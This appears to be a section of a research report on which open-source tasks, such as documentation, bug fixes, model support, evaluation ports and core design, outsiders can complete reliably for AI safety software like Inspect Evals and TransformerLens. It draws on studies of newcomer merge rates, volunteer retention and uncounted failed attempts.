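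Most of the available data cover only whether pull requests were merged. *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code* (Popoola, 2024) covers 17,232 pull requests from a programme in which Google pays students and other newcomers to work on open-source projects with a mentor for about three months. Maintainers merged 85.7% of them, but the average pull request drew 9.5 review comments, so the high rate partly reflects the reviewers' work. The maintainers of Inspect Evals merged all six pull requests that Anthony Duong had submitted by September 2025. In his statement for Arcadia Impact, Duong credited the maintainers with helping him get all six merged.

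None of the three AI safety projects seems to have published figures on how much merged work was still correct a year later. Inspect Evals has some of the data needed, because it raises an evaluation's version number whenever a change may have altered the results. A port still at version 1 a year after its merge has had no such change. However, a faulty port that nobody uses also stays at version 1, so a fair count would include only ports that someone had checked since the merge.

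### Four properties of a task

Four properties probably make a task easier for someone outside the team to finish:

- a written specification, so that the contributor knows what the result should be;
- an independent check, which compares the work with something the contributor didn't produce;
- separation from other code, so that a mistake does little damage elsewhere;
- little need for project history, such as why the maintainers rejected an earlier design.

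The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Specification | Independent check | Separation | Little history needed | Evidence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Good for software in general |
| Bug fix with a reproducible example | Yes | Yes | Varies | Usually | Good for software in general |
| Model support | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Thin: a few cases |
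| Evaluation port | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Thin: many ports, no success rate |
| New framework feature | Seldom | Partly | Varies | No | Thin: a few cases |
| Change to core design | No | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Long-term upkeep | No | Varies | No | No | Indirect: studies of who stays |

Research on newcomers provides some evidence for the list. Many projects label tasks suited to beginners "good first issue". *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) recommends choosing issues with an informative description, available support, and limited demands on scope and skill. Support isn't in the table because it depends more on the project than on the task.

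Sensible advice can still be wrong. Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, collected 15 recommendations for newcomers from earlier research, most of it based on interviews and surveys. Two of them conflicted, with one suggesting a new feature as a first contribution and the other a minor bug fix. They tested the recommendations on 1,155 GitHub projects and five others. Four were associated with a higher chance of acceptance in most contexts, but another four were associated with a lower chance in most projects. Nobody has tested the four properties this way on AI safety software.

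### Documentation and bug fixes

Correcting documentation is one task outsiders can complete reliably. For example, the account JasonGross corrected a parameter name in the TransformerLens documentation. A correction like this needs no special knowledge of the library's design, and anyone can check it against the code.

Fixing a bug takes more skill, but a reproducible example shows how the code should behave and gives reviewers a way to test the fix. For instance, degenfabian reported that Bloom models gave strange output when they reused stored results. The output should be the same with and without stored results, so a reviewer can run the model both ways and compare.

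*More Common Than You Think* (Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa, 2016) studied casual contributors, people who had made a single commit to one of 275 popular GitHub projects. Of the 384 contributions it examined, 30% fixed bugs, 29% changed documentation, 19% added features and 9% reorganised existing code. Only 28 of the 116 bug fixes were linked to a GitHub issue. Many contributors had evidently run into the problem themselves, and in the accompanying survey, the most common motive was solving a problem of their own.

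These percentages show what kinds of work projects accepted, not how often each kind succeeded, because the sample contains no rejected work. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) includes rejections. It follows 37 of the most popular projects on GitHub from July 2021 to June 2025 and identifies 1,117 pull requests in which a newcomer to a project tackled a good first issue. Maintainers merged 53% of them. The table covers the 1,070 pull requests, merged or not, that fitted a single type.

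| Type of task | Pull requests | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 331 | 64.5% | 83.5% | 71.9% | 45.9% | 68.7% |
| New feature | 144 | 53.7% | 54.8% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Documentation | 113 | 68.4% | 65.2% | 42.4% | 47.7% | 52.9% |
| Other | 482 | 57.1% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 40.7% |

Over the whole period, maintainers merged newcomers' bug fixes at the highest rate and their documentation changes at a surprisingly low rate. This is partly because newcomers sent more of their documentation changes in the later years, when maintainers were merging less of almost everything. If newcomers had spread these changes over the four years in the same proportions as bug fixes, maintainers would have merged about 57% of them at each year's rate, still 11 points below bug fixes. The remaining gap may exist because maintainers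 find it easier to agree that a bug is gone than that a new paragraph is an improvement.

The ranking was also unstable. In the last year, features succeeded more often than bug fixes, but the gap was ten points and could easily be chance, with only 35 feature pull requests and 53 bug fixes. The success rate of bug fixes fell by much more than ten points. Hoshikawa and colleagues suggest that AI-generated contributions may have made maintainers warier of newcomers, but they call their evidence anecdotal. If they are right, a bug fix may now fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

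Making a pull request smaller doesn't seem to be enough to get it merged. Merged and unmerged pull requests both changed a median of two files, and neither the amount of code nor the length of the description predicted the outcome. Good first issues are mostly small to begin with, so this is weaker evidence against the value of small changes than it looks. Still, it suggests that a contributor gains little by cutting a few lines from a fix that is already short.

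### Models, ports and new features

Casual contributors manage to add features partly because the new code can be kept separate from other code. Of the 72 new features in the 384 contributions, 24 were in Linux, and most of those added support for a device. Supporting one USB device took eight lines, because the contributor only had to add to Linux's existing list of supported devices. In Paperclip, a Ruby library for handling uploaded files, a contributor with a single commit added 225 lines to connect it to cloud storage services. The new code was in its own module, so the contributor didn't have to deal with the details of the existing code.

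Adding a model to TransformerLens is a similar task, and it can be checked better than most features because the outputs should match those of Hugging Face's version of the model. A new model can still require changes elsewhere in the library. Adding LLaVA, for example, also meant changing the text generation function. The evidence on how reliably outsiders complete this task is thin, because release notes list the models they added but omit failed attempts.

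Porting an evaluation is usually more self-contained than adding a new model. A former iOS engineer who was new to Inspect ported MORU within three weeks. He could consult the benchmark's developers, whereas someone working from a paper may have to guess at missing settings. The check on a port is also weaker than the check on a new model, because it compares scores that vary by chance, and MORU had no published score to compare with.

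Features for a framework are harder to specify, because someone first has to decide what the framework should do. They can also be dropped later even if nothing was wrong with them. For example, joelburget contributed an option to load only a model's first few layers, but TransformerBridge launched without it.

### Core design and upkeep

Changing a project's core design requires agreement as well as code. Even Apollo Research, which had built its own evaluation framework, expected its disagreement over Inspect's design to last. An outsider with less experience or influence would presumably find such a change even harder.

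Jonah Larson worked on the redesign of TransformerLens for several months before he became its primary maintainer, but he already knew Bryce Meyer, who was leading it. His case shows how an outsider can become an insider, but it is weak evidence that outsiders can do core design work in their spare time.

Some upkeep tasks can suit outsiders, such as converting GAIA's data to a standard format. But a project also needs someone to deal with problems that come up next year, and most contributors will have left by then.

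Even paid, mentored students mostly stop contributing. Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *Students' Engagement in Open Source Projects*, traced 367 Summer of Code students from 2013 to 2015. About 40% kept contributing for more than a month after the programme ended, 25% for more than six months and 15% for more than a year. These figures can overstate how long students stayed active, because they are based on the time to each student's last commit. A student who returned once after 13 months would count as having stayed for over a year.

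Popoola reports that 63.5% of students opened at least one pull request in the same project after the programme, but even one opened the following week would count. In addition, 70.7% of the students had already contributed to their project before the programme started.

At the retention rate that Silva and colleagues found, one or two volunteers from an Arcadia Impact cohort of ten would still have been contributing to Inspect Evals a year later. The true number was probably lower, because the cohorts lasted five weeks and the volunteers received no stipend. Matt Fisher did stay and became the main senior engineer, but by then he was working under a paid contract. Projects can therefore rely on volunteers for a repair or a port, but they need another arrangement for the maintenance that follows.

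### Do these findings apply to research software?

Most of these studies cover open-source software in general, and some cover only popular projects. Scientific software often has a narrower group of users, and contributors may need to know the science. *Characterizing the Roles of Contributors in Open-source Scientific Software Projects* (Milewicz, Pinto and Rodeghero, 2020) examined seven such projects. People from outside the research team were typically active for a single day. They made 3.59% of the commits in the average project and 0.06% in the median one.

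Bug fixes again made up a large part of outsiders' work, accounting for more than a third of an average outsider's commits, compared with about 15% for senior staff and 16% for students and postdocs. The researchers used a program to sort commits by the words in their messages, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide. One developer they surveyed said that junior team members start with smaller, peripheral jobs because core development takes a lot of experience.

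The kinds of task outsiders complete therefore seem to carry over better than the amounts. Most of Inspect's users already write code to test models, and some of their employers depend on Inspect, so more of them have the skill and a reason to contribute. Only LBANN, a toolkit for neural networks, had a substantial share of outside commits among the seven projects, at 17.7%. A single project is weak evidence, but LBANN is the closest of the seven to TransformerLens in subject.

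There is also slight evidence that research projects can keep a few of the people they train. *Google Summer of Code* (2019) cites an earlier study of scientific projects in the programme, in which four of 22 students (18%) later became mentors. None of this research covers a task much like porting an evaluation, which is the task Inspect Evals gave outsiders most often, so it can't show how often they succeed at it.

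### Does Anthony Duong refute the pattern?

Duong did much more than fix small bugs. By his own count, maintainers merged 56 of his pull requests in seven months: 28 in Inspect, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in related packages. The 28 in Inspect would have placed him among its fifteen most active accounts in September 2025, since no account outside that group had opened more than 11 pull requests.

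His features included a way to edit scores, support for Google's tool that lets Gemini operate a computer, and sandboxes that users configure with Compose files, a standard format for describing groups of containers. He also wrote examples for researchers, including one on intercepting an agent's web requests. Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on his code for running Harbor tasks, and it based part of another package on one he had developed independently. Meridian's decision to build on his work is better evidence of its value than a merge, although Meridian also took on some of the later upkeep.

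This shows that outsiders can build framework features, but people with only a few spare evenings may still rarely do so. Duong had advantages that few newcomers have. He already maintained SAELens and other open-source tools, and he planned his work on Inspect as a full-time job. He discussed his plans with Marius Hobbhahn, who gave him two grants of $10,000, and he intended to ask Inspect's developers what they needed. Even so, before he started, he listed failing to learn the code quickly enough as a risk to the project.

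Duong's record fits the pattern better than the phrase "new framework features" suggests, because many of his features also had some of the four properties. Six of the eight he lists connect Inspect to another system or file format, such as Google's agents, Amazon's cloud storage or Harbor. The other system's documentation supplies much of the specification, and it is clear whether the connection works. Score editing is the clearest exception, because somebody had to decide how Inspect should record a change to a result.

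Developers may not need a long history with a project to add features or fix bugs. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different* (2024) compares developers who made only one commit to Rust, a programming language project. About 70% of the paid developers' commits added features or fixed bugs, compared with 44.7% of the volunteers'. Someone whose employer needs a feature may have the relevant knowledge and enough paid hours to finish it, then never contribute again. An engineer at METR or Apollo could do the same for Inspect.

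Duong had experience, but he also had some time, money and contacts, so his case doesn't show how much the experience mattered. His money ran out after the two months he had planned, and he worked another five unpaid while he looked for longer-term funding. At the $15,000 a month he gave as his industry salary, seven months would have cost $105,000, or about $1,900 per merged pull request. That might be good value for features that many organisations use, but a project can't count on people working unpaid for five months.

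### Can a port pass its tests and still be wrong?

The main objection to treating ports as reliable outside work is that checking a random subset may miss rare but important cases, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a scorer mishandles an unusual answer format that appears in 2% of a large benchmark's questions. A sample of 20 questions has a 67% chance of containing no such questions, and a sample of 100 still has a 13% chance. Comparing scores on the whole benchmark wouldn't help either, because the fault can change the total by at most two points, well within the ±5% that the maintainers allowed.

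Running a gold solver, which always submits the right answer, on the full dataset would catch some of these faults with almost no effort. It wouldn't reveal a scorer that accepts wrong answers, so the contributor should also submit answers known to be wrong and check that they score zero. Somebody still has to read the logs to find badly worded prompts and broken tools, which neither test would catch.

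An undetected error can also spread when others reuse the code. An AISI staff member told Arcadia Impact that AISI's US counterpart had based its own version of Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. Reuse makes it more likely that someone will find an error, but until then more results depend on the faulty code.

The objection is less serious for the other tasks near the top of the table. A model conversion has to match thousands of output numbers instead of one overall score, and a test for a reproducible bug should fail before the fix and pass after it. These checks aren't perfect, but they are less likely to miss a mistake. Ports therefore probably belong below both tasks on the strictest measure.

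People on the team can also write a port that passes its tests but gives wrong scores. When government users complained about faulty evaluations in 2025, the published summary didn't separate volunteers' ports from those of paid contractors, so the complaints show that some ports were wrong but not whether outsiders' ports were worse. Finding out would require comparing how many corrections each group's ports later needed, allowing for how difficult and how widely used each benchmark was.

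### The attempts nobody counts

Successful contributors are much easier to find than unsuccessful ones. Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018) studied people who had sent pull requests to a project but never had one accepted. In a summary of the research, *What are quasi-contributors and how common are them*, Pinto puts their number at about 70 for every 100 people who had succeeded at least once, which means about 41% of those who tried never got anything merged. The large study of casual contributors excludes all of them.

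The figures for mentored students have a similar problem. Popoola found pull requests through links on the students' own pages about their projects, and a student has little reason to link to rejected work. Silva and colleagues searched for the projects of 866 students and found only 406. If students who achieved less were harder to trace, the real retention rates are lower than the published ones.

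Inspect's overall merge rate of 76% is a poor estimate of the rate for outsiders, because three accounts opened 1,000 of the 1,613 pull requests. If maintainers merged 90% of those 1,000, they merged only 52% of the rest. If they merged 80%, they merged 68% of the rest. The rest also includes some pull requests from staff, so the rate for outsiders could differ from both figures.

Some attempts never become pull requests. In the projects that Hoshikawa and colleagues studied, 73% of good first issues received no pull request from a newcomer, and nobody knows how many people started on one and gave up. It may be possible to count abandoned attempts in Arcadia's cohorts, because each volunteer was supposed to write a development plan before coding. If Arcadia kept the plans, it could compare them with the ports that reached Inspect Evals to see how many volunteers finished.
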